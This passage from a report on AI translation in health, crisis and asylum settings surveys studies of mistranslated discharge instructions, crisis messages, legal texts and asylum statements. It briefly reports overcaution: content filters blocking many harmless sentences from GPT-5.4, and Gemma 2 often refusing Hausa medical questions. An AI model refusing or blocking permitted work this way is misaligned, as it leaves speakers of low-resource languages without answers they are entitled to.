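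Some referrals can endanger the user. In the same evaluation, a Farsi answer referred a political refugee to the Iranian embassy, despite the risk of persecution. In another case, a model told someone to ask the local authorities about enrolling an undocumented child in school, which Respond Crisis Translation warns could lead to detention and deportation. Referring a user to an extension officer, embassy or council office makes sense only if the user can safely contact them.

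The safety of a referral can depend on a detail in the question. If inbound translation turns "I fled because of my politics" into "I left because of politics", the model may refer the user to their own country's embassy, which is a danger to them.

Emergency numbers are easier to check. Physicians rating answers for *Asymmetry between warmth and clinical substance in multilingual consumer health AI* found that only 34.5% of the relevant non-English answers gave the correct local number. None gave the American 911 instead, so the other 65.5% must have given no number or a different wrong one.

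A pipeline might do worse on this point, because translating a Thai or Hebrew question into English removes a strong clue to where the patient lives. Even the original language doesn't always identify the country. Hausa speakers live in Nigeria, Niger and several nearby countries, and a phone number that works in one may not work in another.

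## Translation errors in medical instructions and health advice

Patients leaving an American hospital usually take home written discharge instructions that explain what was wrong, which medicines to take, which symptoms are a reason to come back and whom to call. An assistant's English answer to a health question has much the same mixture of explanation, caveats and referrals, so translating discharge instructions out of English is a close test of the outbound step, $T_{\text{out}}$, on its own.

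A language model's English has fewer typing errors and unexplained acronyms than a busy doctor's, so it may be easier to translate. But a discharged patient has already spoken to a doctor, and US rules require a qualified translator to review machine translations of critical health documents. Someone reading a chatbot's reply in Somali may have no other advice to rely on.

### What a wrong translation does to a patient

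An absurd mistranslation can do less harm than a plausible one. Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, report that Google Translate turned "ibuprofen" into "anti-tank missile" in Armenian. A patient wouldn't act on that, but might go without a painkiller. In Chinese, an instruction to stop taking the blood thinner Coumadin until a doctor had reviewed the results became advice to stop taking "soybean". A patient could follow that advice and keep taking Coumadin when its level was already too high.

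A single word can change a dose or a time. "Once" means eleven in Spanish, so a Spanish speaker could read an untranslated "once a day" as eleven a day. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) describes Albanian instructions for a woman with bleeding in pregnancy in which Google Translate translated "dates" as "appointments".

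If a translation loses the word "not", a warning becomes a recommendation. Translations can also reverse a statement in other ways. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Kanuri sentence about Turkey seizing ventilators on their way to Spain, which Gemini translated into English as Turkey sending ventilators to Spain. These studies don't count lost negations separately, so it is unclear how common they are.

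Some errors remove or replace a symptom that should send a patient back to hospital. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) describes a list of reasons to call a heart specialist after a catheter procedure. The English list included limping, but the translation had an unintelligible word in its place. In another text, "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry".

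An omission can remove a condition, a whole instruction or a single important word. In one of the most serious examples from Martos and colleagues, the English instructions told patients who felt unwell to take their rescue and controller medicines. The translation kept the part about feeling unwell but left out the medicines. In the Albanian pregnancy instructions, ChatGPT-4 left "fetal" out of "fetal heart rate", so the reader could think the result was about her own heart.

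Sometimes patients can't read the translated text at all. When Taira and colleagues first prepared their Farsi worksheets, the words ran from left to right instead of right to left, and the page was illegible. When Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini for Kurmanji Kurdish, both produced Sorani Kurdish, which uses a different script. Unreadable text leaves patients without advice, but they know they are missing it.

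### Inaccurate, potentially harmful and harmful

A translation is inaccurate if its meaning differs from the English, and potentially harmful if a rater thinks it could hurt a patient who acted on it. Observed harm means that a patient was hurt. In a 2019 study by Khoong and colleagues, summarised by Taira and colleagues, professional translators found 8% of Google Translate's Spanish translations inaccurate but only 2% potentially harmful. For Chinese, the figures were 19% and 8%. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues later tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency department instructions. Both tools translated at least 90% of Spanish and Chinese sentences accurately but did less well in Russian, and the potential for clinical harm was 6% or less.

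Studies differ in which errors they count as serious, so their percentages are hard to compare. Martos and colleagues used a five-point scale on which 1 meant that an error would harm the patient, 2 that it would impair care and 3 that it would delay care. They counted all three as "clinically impactful". By this broad standard, even professional human translators made clinically impactful errors in 20% of the Chinese passages, more than three times the highest rate of potential harm that Kong and colleagues report for software. Comparing machine and human translations within one study is more reliable because the same people judged both.

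None of these studies followed patients after they went home. Whether an error causes harm depends partly on whether the reader notices it. A parent who reads about a misplaced "test tube", where the English said a feeding tube, may ring the hospital, ask a bilingual relative or ignore the line, but has no reason to do any of these things if the text is fluent and an instruction is missing. Harm also depends on what the patient would have received otherwise. Wu and colleagues cite research in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received discharge instructions in it. For many of the others, the alternative to a flawed translation may be instructions in English.

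### How far other languages lag behind Spanish

Taira and colleagues tested Google Translate between March 2019 and February 2020 on 20 phrases that emergency departments often use. Twenty bilingual volunteers, none of whom worked in health care, read the translations and explained in English what they meant. The translations kept the original meaning 94% of the time in Spanish, 90% in Tagalog, 82.5% in Korean, 81.7% in Chinese, 77.5% in Vietnamese, 67.5% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian.

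Only two people rated the Armenian translations, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 71%. The Spanish and Chinese results nearly matched those Khoong and colleagues got from professional translators, which suggests that ordinary readers and professionals can agree about accuracy.

Translation accuracy depends on the difficulty of the English text as well as the target language. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate for Diabetes Education Material* (Chen, Acosta and Barry, 2016) found that Google Translate got full marks for "Stop smoking" in both Spanish and Chinese but made more mistakes as the sentences became harder to read. Testing a translator on short phrases may therefore overestimate its accuracy on full answers.

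A 2024 study in *Pediatrics* tested translations of 20 standardised paediatric discharge instructions into Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Haitian Creole. ChatGPT and Google Translate did about as well as professional translators in Spanish and Portuguese. In Haitian Creole, 33.3% of ChatGPT's translations and 23.3% of Google Translate's had potentially clinically significant errors, compared with 8.3% of professional translations, according to Medical Xpress (2024).

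Martos and colleagues used 34 instructions, with a median length of 243 words, that a children's hospital in Seattle had given to families in 2023 and 2024. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a dedicated translation model, each translated every text, and the researchers divided the texts into sections of about 30 to 80 words. Other professional translators then scored the sections without knowing whether a person or Azure had translated them. The table shows the share of sections, and of whole instructions, with at least one clinically impactful error.

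| Language | Sections: machine | Sections: professional | Whole instructions: machine | Whole instructions: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The Somali result is the worst in any of these hospital studies. But the Chinese results were also poor, so a shortage of digital text can't be the only cause. Martos and colleagues point out that machine translation also works less well between languages with very different sentence structures.

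The table also shows why the length of an answer matters. If each section has a probability $p$ of containing a serious error, and the sections are independent, the probability that an answer of $n$ sections contains at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

At the Spanish error rate of 7% per section, a text of four sections has about a 25% chance of containing at least one error if errors are independent, which is close to the 24% in the table. A 200-word chatbot answer is about four sections long. Errors can also cluster in the same instructions. The professional Spanish translations had errors in as many sections as the machine translations, but in half as many instructions.

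The Seattle results don't apply to general language models. Before the main test, the hospital's staff compared Azure's dedicated translator with a language model on two instructions per language. The language staff preferred Azure's translator, and the informatics staff worried that a language model would make things up. Developers also can't assume that Azure's translator has improved since then, because its translations into Somali got significantly worse between 2025 and 2026, according to Bansal and colleagues' automatic scores.

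### Fewer mistranslations but more omissions

General language models seem to make different mistakes from dedicated translation models. *OpenWHO* (Merx, Suominen and colleagues, 2025) compared how the two kinds translated a World Health Organization course about hand hygiene from English into nine lower-resource languages, including Somali, Armenian and Sinhala. The course had been behind a login page, so the models were unlikely to have seen it in training.

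On chrF++, a version of chrF that also compares words, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored an average of 4.8 points higher than NLLB-54B, the largest version of the dedicated translation model NLLB-200. Their scores were very close in French, Russian and Spanish.

Another language model, Kimi K2, then labelled the errors. The table shows how many more or fewer errors Gemini made than NLLB. The averages cover eight languages, because NLLB doesn't support Tetun.

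| Type of error | Average difference | Georgian | Kazakh | Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | −15.1 | −33 | −4 | −25 |
| Wrong term | −4.6 | −10 | +1 | +6 |
| Text left untranslated | −4.1 | −8 | 0 | −4 |
| Omission | +3.9 | +1 | +13 | −1 |
| Translation more specific than the English | +5.5 | −7 | +19 | +18 |

Gemini made more omissions in seven of the eight languages. The increase was usually small, and in most languages mistranslations fell by more than omissions rose. Kazakh was an exception, with only four fewer mistranslations and 13 more omissions.

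These counts don't show which model is safer, because a missing adjective counts the same as a missing dose. Omissions also deserve more weight because readers are less likely to notice them. Back-translation can expose a missing sentence, but only if someone compares the result with the English.

A translation that is more specific than the English can also be dangerous. If "a painkiller" becomes "aspirin" in translation, a parent may give a child a medicine that the English answer never recommended.

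The error counts come from an AI judge that nobody has validated for low-resource languages, so they are more reliable for the direction of the differences than for their size. Gemini did better than the other model in Somali, but Somali had the worst overall error score of the eight languages for both models.

Much of Gemini's lead on chrF++ came from giving it a whole document to translate. It was about as good as NLLB when translating sentence by sentence. With the full text, its average score rose by 3.3 points, and by slightly more when it also reviewed its own translation. A translator could infer from context that "tube" in a paragraph about feeding means a feeding tube. A pipeline with a capable language model in the outbound step should probably translate the whole answer at once. However, the model might omit more from a longer text, and the error counts don't measure this risk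 because they come from sentence-by-sentence translation.

### Crisis messages

In 2026, Bansal and colleagues tested commercial systems on pandemic-related sentences in 36 languages and dialects. The systems included Google Translate, Microsoft's translator, three GPT models and smaller versions of Gemini and Claude. Four people compared a sample of the translations with a correct English version and rated them from 1 to 5. The raters scored only translations into English, so their scores are evidence about inbound translation.

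| Language | System | Critical errors | Usable sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Microsoft | 0–2.4% | 95.2–100% |
| Hindi | Gemini | 0–2.4% | 97.6–100% |
| Lingala | Microsoft | 7.1% | 75.6% |
| Lingala | Gemini | 7.1% | 81.0% |
| Tigrinya (Eritrean) | Microsoft | 11.3% | 65.5% |
| Tigrinya (Eritrean) | Gemini | 6.6% | 85.1% |
| Dinka | Gemini | 38.1–59.5% | 19.1–33.3% |

For Hindi and Dinka, all four people rated the same 42 sentences, and the ranges show how much they disagreed. For the other languages, they rated 168 sentences between them. "Critical" meant a score of 1, which covered incomprehensible text as well as misleading or dangerous mistakes. "Usable" meant a score of 3 or more, so a usable sentence could still contain errors and take some effort to understand.

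Some of the worst translations were fluent English that had nothing to do with the original. GPT-4o translated the Nigerian Fulfulde for "since you have a fever" as "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray." Gemini sometimes translated the Fulfulde for "fever" as "frog". It also turned a neutral sentence about measuring mortality into a claim that people were using tricks to inflate the death toll.

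OpenAI's content filters wrongly blocked many other sentences. When GPT-5.4 was translating into English, the filters blocked 27% of Lingala sentences, 18% of Luganda and 5% of Hausa. Bansal and colleagues couldn't tell whether the filters had misjudged harmless text or reacted to offensive mistranslations. They saw no such blocking with Gemini or Claude.

For translation out of English, the researchers relied on automatic scores. They called a system usable if it scored at least 30 on BLEU and 45 on chrF++, and borderline if it met only one threshold. Of the 19 languages and dialects that aid organisations had prioritised, only Khmer and Lingala had a usable system. Hausa was borderline, and Amharic met neither threshold. Swahili, which the researchers grouped with the major regional languages, was usable in both directions.

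Even the two exceptions, Khmer and Lingala, are doubtful. Khmer doesn't put spaces between words, so the software scored it by character, which tends to produce higher scores. In Lingala, Microsoft scored 65.6 on chrF++ and the next best system scored 46.1, possibly because Microsoft's translator was trained on the test sentences. The researchers suspect this of some systems in high-resource languages.

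The thresholds are also uncertain. The human ratings suggested that a BLEU score of about 23.5 might be enough, which would classify some borderline systems as usable. But that estimate is based on seven sets of translations, all into English.

Ticona and Anastasopoulos concluded that open models were too unreliable for sending crisis messages. The results for commercial systems suggest the same for most of the priority languages. Developers also can't rely on old tests of a commercial service. Microsoft's chrF++ score for translation into Pashto fell from 46.6 in 2023 to 37.8 in 2025, and recovered only to 39.5 in 2026. An assistant that used the service could have become worse at answering Pashto speakers without its developers changing anything.

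### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Some studies of general language models are more encouraging. Wu and colleagues used the September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate to translate four sets of emergency department instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. One professional translator per language rated the results. Copilot and Google Translate each produced potentially harmful translations of two of the four Albanian texts and one of the Portuguese texts, while ChatGPT-4 produced none in any language.

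ChatGPT-4's average quality score was 3.75 out of 5 in Albanian, 3.94 in Portuguese and 3.69 in Vietnamese, so Albanian was not obviously behind. None of the 12 Albanian translations was found to be potentially harmful, but the sample is small. Even if one in five Albanian translations were potentially harmful, there would be about a 7% chance of finding none in a sample of 12. The evidence for English and Spanish is similar. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* found Claude Sonnet's output clinically acceptable, with one case flagged for regional vocabulary.

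 That pilot study covered no other language, and Spanish was already the strongest language in the older tests.

Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, found no significant gap at all by their main measure. They had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2, all from 2025, translate 22 leaflets about vaccines and cancer into eight languages. The same model then translated each leaflet back into English. If $x$ is the English leaflet, $B$ is translation back into English and $v$ turns a text into a vector, the score was

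$$\cos\big(v(x),\ v(B(T_{\text{out}}(x)))\big)$$

A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The average score was 0.952 for the low-resource languages, Tagalog and Haitian Creole, and 0.948 for the high-resource ones. Using a different model to translate back into English made almost no difference.

This score is a weak test of safety. Professional translations scored between 0.92 and 0.94 on it, while Claude's scored 0.987. When translated back, a literal translation is closer to the original wording than a natural one, so the score may favor literal translations, and Claude's higher result probably doesn't mean that it translates better than professionals. Anyaegbuna and colleagues also acknowledge that the score can miss an invented dose or a "do not take" that has become "take". When they compared the translations with professional ones using COMET, the low-resource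 languages did score lower, at 0.837 against 0.879, though COMET itself may be less reliable in those languages.

Medical experts gave high marks to machine translations of medical test items, such as exam questions. In *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), two experts per language checked 1,000 items. On a five-point scale, the average accuracy score was 4.50 in Swahili and 4.60 in Zulu, compared with 4.92 in Spanish. The experts changed only 1.8% of the words in Swahili and 1.1% in Zulu.

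The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| Study | Text | Lower-resource languages | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martos and colleagues | Real discharge instructions, median 243 words | Somali | Professional translators |
| Wu and colleagues | Four discharge instructions, 65–109 words | Albanian | One professional translator per language |
| Anyaegbuna and colleagues | Published patient leaflets | Tagalog, Haitian Creole | Automatic scores |
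| *HealMed* | Medical test items | Swahili, Zulu | Medical experts |
| Merx and colleagues | Health course | Nine, including Somali | Automatic scores and an AI judge |

The raters evidently had different standards. The experts in *HealMed* gave machine translations into Swahili 4.50 for accuracy, while the translators in Seattle gave professional human translations into Somali only 4.28 for meaning. A doctor may also understand a clumsy medical sentence that would confuse a patient. Raters also disagree about when to translate a term. The translators who worked with Wu and colleagues objected to English acronyms but wanted medicine names left in English so that a pharmacist would recognise them. A Thai clinician consulted for *HealMed* preferred to leave many technical terms in English because they have no authoritative Thai equivalent.

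The texts also differed in difficulty, which may help explain the contrasting results for Vietnamese. Wu and colleagues found no potentially harmful translations from any of their three tools, while Martos and colleagues found clinically impactful errors in 82% of the machine-translated instructions. The Seattle texts that Martos and colleagues used were longer, and doctors had written them for real patients rather than for a study. The team also used a different translator and a broader definition of a serious error. Public leaflets are probably easier to translate than either set of texts, because editors have polished them and the models may have seen them in training. When Anyaegbuna and colleagues shuffled the leaflets' sentences to test whether the models had seen them, most scores barely changed, but Claude's Tagalog score fell by 6%.

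Low-resource languages also differ greatly from one another. The models left 68% of the English medical terms in the Tagalog leaflets untranslated, as is normal in medical Tagalog. Leaving a term in English avoids mistranslating it, but doesn't help a patient who doesn't know the English word. Good results in Tagalog are therefore weak evidence that the models would translate well into Somali, Hausa or Dinka.

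The closest comparison between older and newer models is in Haitian Creole. In the 2024 study, human raters found potentially clinically significant errors in a third of ChatGPT's translations. The 2025 models scored as well in Haitian Creole as in Spanish, but they were tested on leaflets and scored automatically. The newer models may well be better, but these results don't measure how much less often they make dangerous errors.

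## Translation errors in asylum and other legal matters

A US court denied asylum to a Pashto-speaking refugee from Afghanistan because her written application didn't match her first interviews. She had told interviewers that she was alone during a particular event, but the application seemed to mention other people with her. In 2020, Uma Mirkhail, a translator with Respond Crisis Translation, reviewed the documents and found that an automated translation tool had changed "I" to "we", according to Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023).

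Later accounts disagree about the language. An unnamed translator in PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023) described a "recent" case with the same error and outcome, but said the language was Dari, the Afghan variety of Persian. *The Automation of Deportation?* (Browning, 2025) repeats the Dari version. AI Incident Database's *Incident 532* gives the language as Pashto, but names US Citizenship and Immigration Services as the agency that used the tool, which the original report does not. There may have been two cases, but one is more likely because the PBS programme was about Rest of World's investigation and the details match closely. Pashto is better supported because the original report names the translator who checked the documents.

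The reports don't explain why the tool made the mistake, but it may have confused Pashto with Dari. The word *mā* is spelled the same in both languages, but it means "I" in Pashto past-tense sentences such as "I saw the soldiers" and "we" in Dari.

### How a wrong pronoun damages credibility

Asylum seekers often can't prove what happened to them, so officials rely heavily on whether their accounts are consistent. US law lets an immigration judge consider any inconsistency between an applicant's spoken and written statements, even on a point that isn't central to the claim. A translation error could therefore lead to a refusal in five steps:

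1. An applicant tells an official, through an interpreter, that she hid alone.
2. She later writes "I hid in the house" in Pashto, and a translation tool produces "We hid in the house".
3. She can't read the English. Her lawyer can't read the Pashto, and the English sentence is grammatical and plausible.
4. An official compares the English statement with the English record of the interview and finds that only one of them mentions other people.
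5. The official concludes that she has changed her story.

Because the English reads well, nobody compares it with the Pashto. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) cites research in which clumsy wording reduced people's trust in a translation more than errors in meaning did.

Inconsistencies are weaker evidence of lying if the translator can cause them. Their strength as evidence depends on the ratio

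$$\frac{P(\text{inconsistency} \mid \text{false account})}{P(\text{inconsistency} \mid \text{true account})}$$

Suppose that 50% of false accounts and 10% of true ones contain an inconsistency, so inconsistencies are five times as common in false accounts. If machine translation independently adds an inconsistency to 30% of all accounts, the shares rise to 65% and 37%, and the ratio falls from 5 to about 1.8. An official who initially thinks an account is equally likely to be true or false, and then finds an inconsistency, should put the chance that it is false at 64%. An official who doesn't know about the translation errors would put it at 83%. These numbers are hypothetical, but any errors that affect true and false accounts alike will push the ratio towards 1.

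AI summaries can distance officials further from the applicant's words. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, reports that the UK Home Office uses generative AI tools, including one that summarises the case, in every asylum decision. Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July, and the Home Office doesn't tell claimants about the summaries. The report is not about translation, but a summary of a mistranslated statement would probably repeat the error and omit details that might have exposed it.

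### Other reported cases

Dialect and slang can cause errors even in languages with plenty of digital text. Browning retells the story of "Carlos", a Brazilian who fled after his son was murdered in front of him. He spoke Portuguese and could not read or write. Staff at a detention centre in California spoke only English and Spanish, so they used a translation app, which could not handle his regional dialect. His application gave his home city, Belo Horizonte, as "beautiful horizon", and his account of what he had suffered included "to shoot dead my son, in the police I was slapped".

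In another case, a Spanish speaker fleeing domestic violence called her father *mi jefe*, a colloquial expression that literally means "my boss". The translation tool translated the phrase literally, and the authorities denied her application. Browning does not say how much the error contributed to the decision.

The news site Context reported in 2023 that translation apps had also turned names into months and given incorrect time frames. In one case, lawyers missed a crucial detail in a woman's account of domestic abuse because the app kept breaking down and they ran out of time. Muhammed Yaseen of Respond Crisis Translation told Rest of World that the tools he had tested could not translate some Dari dialect words for relatives, or some military ranks. A wrong rank could seriously weaken the claim of a former soldier who fears persecution for fighting alongside US forces.

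The same organisation is the source of a widely repeated figure. According to Browning, its founder, Ariel Koren, said one of its translators estimated that 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on had problems with machine translation. In the earlier Rest of World report, however, Yaseen predicted that relying on machines would make at least 40% of decisions on Afghan applications incorrect. If Yaseen is the translator Koren meant, his prediction may have turned into an estimate of past cases as people repeated it.

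These case reports come from advocates and journalists and don't measure how often errors occur. Many are from Respond Crisis Translation, which opposes using machine translation for asylum claims and is likely to hear about cases that went wrong. But errors that nobody notices go unreported, so the true number could be higher or lower than these cases suggest. Most of the cases date from 2023 or earlier, when translation tools were weaker.

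*AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026) describes a UK asylum appeal decided in October 2026. A witness wrote a letter in Arabic calling the appellant a distinguished member of the Muslim Brotherhood. He translated it with ChatGPT and asked his daughter to compare the two versions. The English version ended with ChatGPT's offer to adapt it into a formal affidavit. The appellant's solicitors filed the letter with the offer still in it, and the judge noticed it.

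Nobody argued that using ChatGPT made the letter less reliable. The argument against the witness was that he had described a bigger political role for the appellant than the appellant himself had described. A translation that used a stronger word could create such a difference, although nothing suggests that this happened here.

Using a translation tool can count against people even when the translation is correct. Browning cites two Canadian immigration cases in which decision-makers took a couple's use of one as a sign that their relationship might not be genuine. A US federal court in Kansas ruled in 2018 that Google Translate was not an effective way to obtain someone's consent to a search. The government bore the consequences of relying on machine translation in that case, whereas the applicant bore them in the Afghan case.

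### When "must" becomes "may"

Researchers have studied legal translation more systematically in laws and court judgments than in asylum statements. One concern is mistranslation of the words that separate duties from choices. Nasser and Fathi (2026), in *AI-Driven Analysis of Modality in the English Translation of the Iraqi Constitution*, contrast "The applicant must file the appeal within 30 days", which imposes a duty, with "A party may appeal the decision", which gives a right. If a translator replaced "must" with "may" in the first sentence, a reader could think the deadline was optional.

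Salih and Hussien, in *Exploring the Challenges of AI Translation of Modal Verbs*, found that AI systems frequently translated the English "shall" into Arabic words that express possibility or permission, while human translators typically preserved the sense of duty. "Shall" is especially difficult to translate because it can also refer to the future.

In *Evaluating the translation of deontic and epistemic modal expressions in legal texts*, Su, Kwok and Liu (2026) compared GPT-4 with human translators on 50 Hong Kong court judgments in Chinese and English. GPT-4 generally followed the conventions of legal translation, but it changed the type or strength of expressions of duty, permission and certainty more often than the human translators did. It also handled these expressions with less variety, as Google Translate did in the study by Comstock and colleagues.

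Some of these changes may be harmless, since human translators make them too. Translating a duty can require a change of grammar. Article 18 of the Iraqi constitution expresses a duty with an Arabic preposition, roughly "upon whoever takes a senior post", and the United Nations translation correctly uses "must". When Nasser and Fathi used AI to find such expressions, they had to correct its analysis because it identified the noun "freedom" as a sign of permission when a preposition expressed it. Software that checks translations by looking for the usual equivalents of "must" and "may" could make similar mistakes.

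Arabic and Chinese both have a great deal of digital text, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. These results therefore show that the problem exists, but they do not measure how often a current system would mistranslate a duty as a choice in Hausa or Pashto.

### Court judgments in Indian languages

India's Supreme Court and high courts work in English, so many people need a translation to read the judgments in their own cases. Justice KV Viswanathan of the Supreme Court looked up an AI Hindi translation of his first judgment there. The judgment began "leave granted", which means that the court has agreed to hear a full appeal. The AI had translated this as *chutti swikriti*, so a litigant would read that their time off had been approved. Viswanathan described the error in a speech reported in Bar and Bench's *‘Leave granted’ became ‘Chutti swikriti’* (2026). Bar and Bench's *Flip side of AI translation?*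 reported a similar remark by a Supreme Court judge in 2024, with slightly different Hindi.

Newer models may avoid that mistake. In *Evaluation of LLM for English to Hindi Legal Domain Machine Translation Systems* (2025), human evaluators rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 among the three best systems. The ranking doesn't show how many serious errors they made.

A more detailed test covers Mizo, a language of north-eastern India with about 830,000 speakers. Singh, Boyshana and colleagues (2026), in *Towards English–Mizo Legal Machine Translation*, had professionals translate court judgments from English and used 11,522 sentence pairs to train a medium-sized version of NLLB-200. They then tested it on 1,000 other sentences, chosen to include difficult features such as legal terms and names.

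The extra training raised the average BLEU score from 20.3 to 27.5 and the chrF++ score from 42.6 to 50.4. The improved model would count as borderline by the thresholds that Bansal and colleagues used for crisis messages. The table shows how this model handled the 230 test sentences chosen for their legal terms.

| Result | Sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Made the same choice as the human translator | 150 | 65.2% |
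| Kept an English word where the human used Mizo | 50 | 21.7% |
| Used Mizo where the human kept an English word | 19 | 8.3% |
| Chose a Mizo word that changed the legal meaning | 5 | 2.2% |
| Left the text in English | 4 | 1.7% |
| Cut the text short or omitted a clause | 2 | 0.9% |

The most serious errors were among the rarest. In one, the model translated "accused" as *pawikhawihtu*, or "troublemaker". An accused person may be innocent, so the translation implies something the court has not decided. If the model had kept "accused" in English, a Mizo speaker might not have understood the word but could have asked what it meant.

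Mizo has no traditional vocabulary for many concepts in Indian law. The professional translators nearly always kept "court" and "bail" in English, but usually replaced "accused" and "conviction" with Mizo words. A translation model therefore can't keep every legal term in English. It has to learn which ones to borrow, and standard metrics such as BLEU are a poor guide to whether it has learned this. Sentences chosen for their abbreviations, which a model can copy, scored 34.1 on BLEU, while those chosen for their legal terms scored 19.7.

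The model was more reliable with names, case numbers and dates. It correctly reproduced 814 of the 842 that the human translators had copied unchanged. But some of the remaining errors could matter. For example, the model changed "District Councils" to a single council, which might lead a reader to the wrong public body.

Singh and colleagues tested only one open model, so a large commercial system might do better. Their error rates apply to deliberately difficult sentences rather than whole judgments. *AssamLegalTrans* (Singh, Baruah and colleagues, 2026) tested several open and commercial systems on court judgments and found that legal terms and names were also among the main difficulties in Assamese.

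### How legal errors differ from medical ones

Exact wording matters more in legal texts than in health information. A health leaflet can usually say "high blood pressure" instead of "hypertension" without changing the advice, but replacing "petitioner" with "appellant" can change a person's legal position. Similarly, if a deadline of "within 30 days of the date on the letter" becomes "within 30 days of receiving the letter", someone whose letter took a week to arrive could appeal a week late.

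The right answer also depends more on the country for legal questions than for medical ones. For example, a right of appeal exists only where the law provides one.

The consequences also depend on the direction of translation. When a court translates a judgment for a litigant, the original remains the official version. According to Bar and Bench, the Delhi High Court has published Hindi translations of some judgments with a notice that only the English version is authentic. A mistake in the Hindi doesn't change the ruling, but it can mislead the person who has to comply.

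An error in the English translation of an applicant's statement can become part of the official record, and officials may then compare what she says later with a sentence she never wrote. Correcting the error can look like another change to her story unless she still has the original and someone can translate it properly. Unlike a patient, who may return to the doctor if she gets worse after following mistranslated instructions, an applicant may learn of a translation error only after a refusal, if at all.

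### Legal advice from a pipeline

There is much less evidence about legal advice from a pivot-translation pipeline than about translated documents. The studies of judgments and laws cover only translation, not search or a model's written answers. The Taraaz evaluation came closer, but its models answered directly in each language. AIKosh's *BhashaBench-Legal* tests knowledge of Indian law with questions from more than 50 exams, but only in English and Hindi. It could help a developer choose a model to write the English answer, but not determine whether that answer would still be accurate after translation into Mizo.

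The document studies still suggest what could go wrong. If inbound translation turns "I have been accused of theft" into "I have been convicted of theft", the assistant may explain how to appeal to someone who first needs a defence lawyer. Outbound translation could also damage a correct English answer, as in these invented examples:

| English answer | Meaning after translation | Possible result |
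|---|---|---|
| "You must include form B." | "You can include form B." | The user leaves out a required form. |
| "You may not leave the country." | "You might not leave the country." | The user travels and loses their claim. |
| "You may appeal this decision." | "You might appeal this decision." | The user doesn't realise they have a right to appeal. |

Someone who asks a lawyer or advice centre to check the answer might find the mistake in time. That is less likely if the assistant also prepares the paperwork, as Jugalbandi Studio allows. If such an assistant translated a user's "I" as "we" and put it straight into an English form, the user could sign a false statement without seeing it in a language they can read.

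## Whether the pivot does better or worse than answering directly

A leaflet or a court judgment usually goes through one translation. A question to a pivot-translation pipeline goes through two, with a language model in between, so a critical detail has three chances to get lost. Suppose a woman asks about malaria tablets and mentions that she is pregnant. Inbound translation keeps the pregnancy with probability 0.95, the model turns it into the right caveat with probability 0.90, and outbound translation keeps the caveat with probability 0.95. If the three steps fail independently, the caveat reaches her with probability

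$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \approx 0.81$$

These numbers are illustrative, and real failures probably overlap, because wording that is hard for one step is often hard for the next. If the translators lost only details that the model would have missed anyway, 90% of details would survive, which would raise the figure by about nine points. If no detail failed at more than one step, 80% would survive, which would lower it by about one point.

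Answering directly avoids both translation steps, but it beats this hypothetical pipeline only if the model interprets the question correctly and states the caveat clearly in the woman's language more than 81% of the time. A model that does this 90% of the time in English may do it far less often in Hausa.

### Clinical answers in Hausa

In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models 12 questions in English and Hausa about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. For each disease, one question was about treatment, one described an emergency, one invited a dangerous answer and one was about whether a traditional remedy was enough. In one question, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop treatment, which normally lasts six months.

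Five of the models had 4–9 billion parameters and could run offline on an ordinary computer. The sixth was a frontier model (one of the most capable available), which the researchers accessed through Google's Gemini service. Two fluent Hausa speakers independently scored all 128 responses against Nigerian treatment guidelines, giving 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a partially correct one, 0 for a wrong, missing or unintelligible one, and −1 for an actively harmful one.

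| Models | Average in English | Average in Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Five small local models | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| One frontier model | 2.00 | 1.75 |

The second rater's Hausa averages were slightly higher, at 0.18 for the small models and 2.00 for the frontier model. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the small models, not in Hausa.

The evidence about the frontier model is limited, though. The researchers lost some of its answers to service errors, and the published averages fit exactly if it contributed only eight responses, all about tuberculosis and four in each language. Its average of 1.75 would then mean three correct answers and one partially correct one. The small models would have averaged 0.05 on the same four questions in Hausa, so the gap would still be wide.

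The small models failed in different ways. MedGemma (4B), a model adapted for medicine, returned nothing for most of the Hausa questions. Llama 3.1 (8B) answered a substantial minority of the Hausa questions in Swahili. Gemma 2 (9B) did best, with an average score of 0.67, but often refused to answer. Qwen 2.5 (7B) had the largest drop in score, from 1.83 to −0.33.

The raters agreed well about correctness but poorly about harm. Gabriel and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

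$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

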